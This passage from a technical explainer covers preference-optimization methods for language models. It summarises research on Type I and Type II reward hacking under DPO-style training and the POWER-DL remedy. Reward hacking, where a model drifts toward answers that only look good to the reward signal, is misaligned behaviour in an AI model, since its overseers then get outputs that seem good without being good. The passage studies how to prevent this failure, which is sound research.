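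Distillation performed about as well as earlier direct methods when the preference data were unbiased, and significantly better than DPO and IPO when the data were biased. The pessimistic version did particularly well. This is evidence for using a separate reward model, but biased labels are a different problem from missing coverage.

The same paper gives a simple example of what DPO may do without a finite target. In a model that ignores word order, training on one preference pair moves probability towards strings that repeat only the token most overrepresented in the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Preferred answers that closely resemble the rejected ones lose probability fastest, which is consistent with the CHES results.

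### Two kinds of reward hacking

All these methods are meant to stop a policy from moving to answers that only seem good. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) calls this shift Type I reward hacking and distinguishes it from Type II, in which a good answer with few labels looks bad by chance and training makes the model worse by lowering that answer's probability.

They prove that both can happen with three responses. In the Type I case, most of the data cover the best response, but an unlucky label favours a poor, rarely sampled one. With at least 10% probability, DPO, IPO, SimPO and χPO (for β up to 1/3) then lose more than 0.15 points of reward on a scale from 0 to 1, however many comparisons the data contain. In the Type II case, the initial model is already the best one available, and training lowers its reward by more than 0.1 with the same probability. This result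 also covers DPO with a supervised loss. Neither result contradicts χPO's guarantee, because the data don't come from the initial model.

The proofs restrict policies so that no response can be more than e times as likely as another. If the initial model is uniform, as in the paper's illustration of Type I, every policy in this class is within about 0.12 nats of it in reverse KL. The loss of reward therefore doesn't require a large departure from the reference.

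Their remedy, POWER-DL, has a part for each problem. POWER replaces the KL penalty with a weighted entropy and maximises a pessimistic reward, so the policy can move far from the initial model towards answers that the data cover well. Dynamic labels gradually change a pair's label during training so that the gradient fades for untrustworthy pairs. In DPO's terms, a label l between 0 and 1 makes the gradient proportional to l − σ(βh), which vanishes as l approaches the model's prediction. This keeps the policy near the initial model on those pairs without penalising every answer.

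Rashidinejad and Tian report that POWER-DL outperformed DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard. These are the largest gains across several datasets and starting models, so typical gains were smaller. POWER-DL also maintained or improved accuracy on GSM8K, whereas DPO and SimPO sometimes reduced it substantially.

Pessimism can make Type II worse. Suppose the reference model already gives a good answer a high probability, but an unlucky label leads one of PEPO's policies to give it a low one. The minimum across the policies is then low, even if every other policy still gives the answer a high probability. PEPO's guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it only ensures that PEPO matches policies the data cover well, and the reference model may not be one of them.
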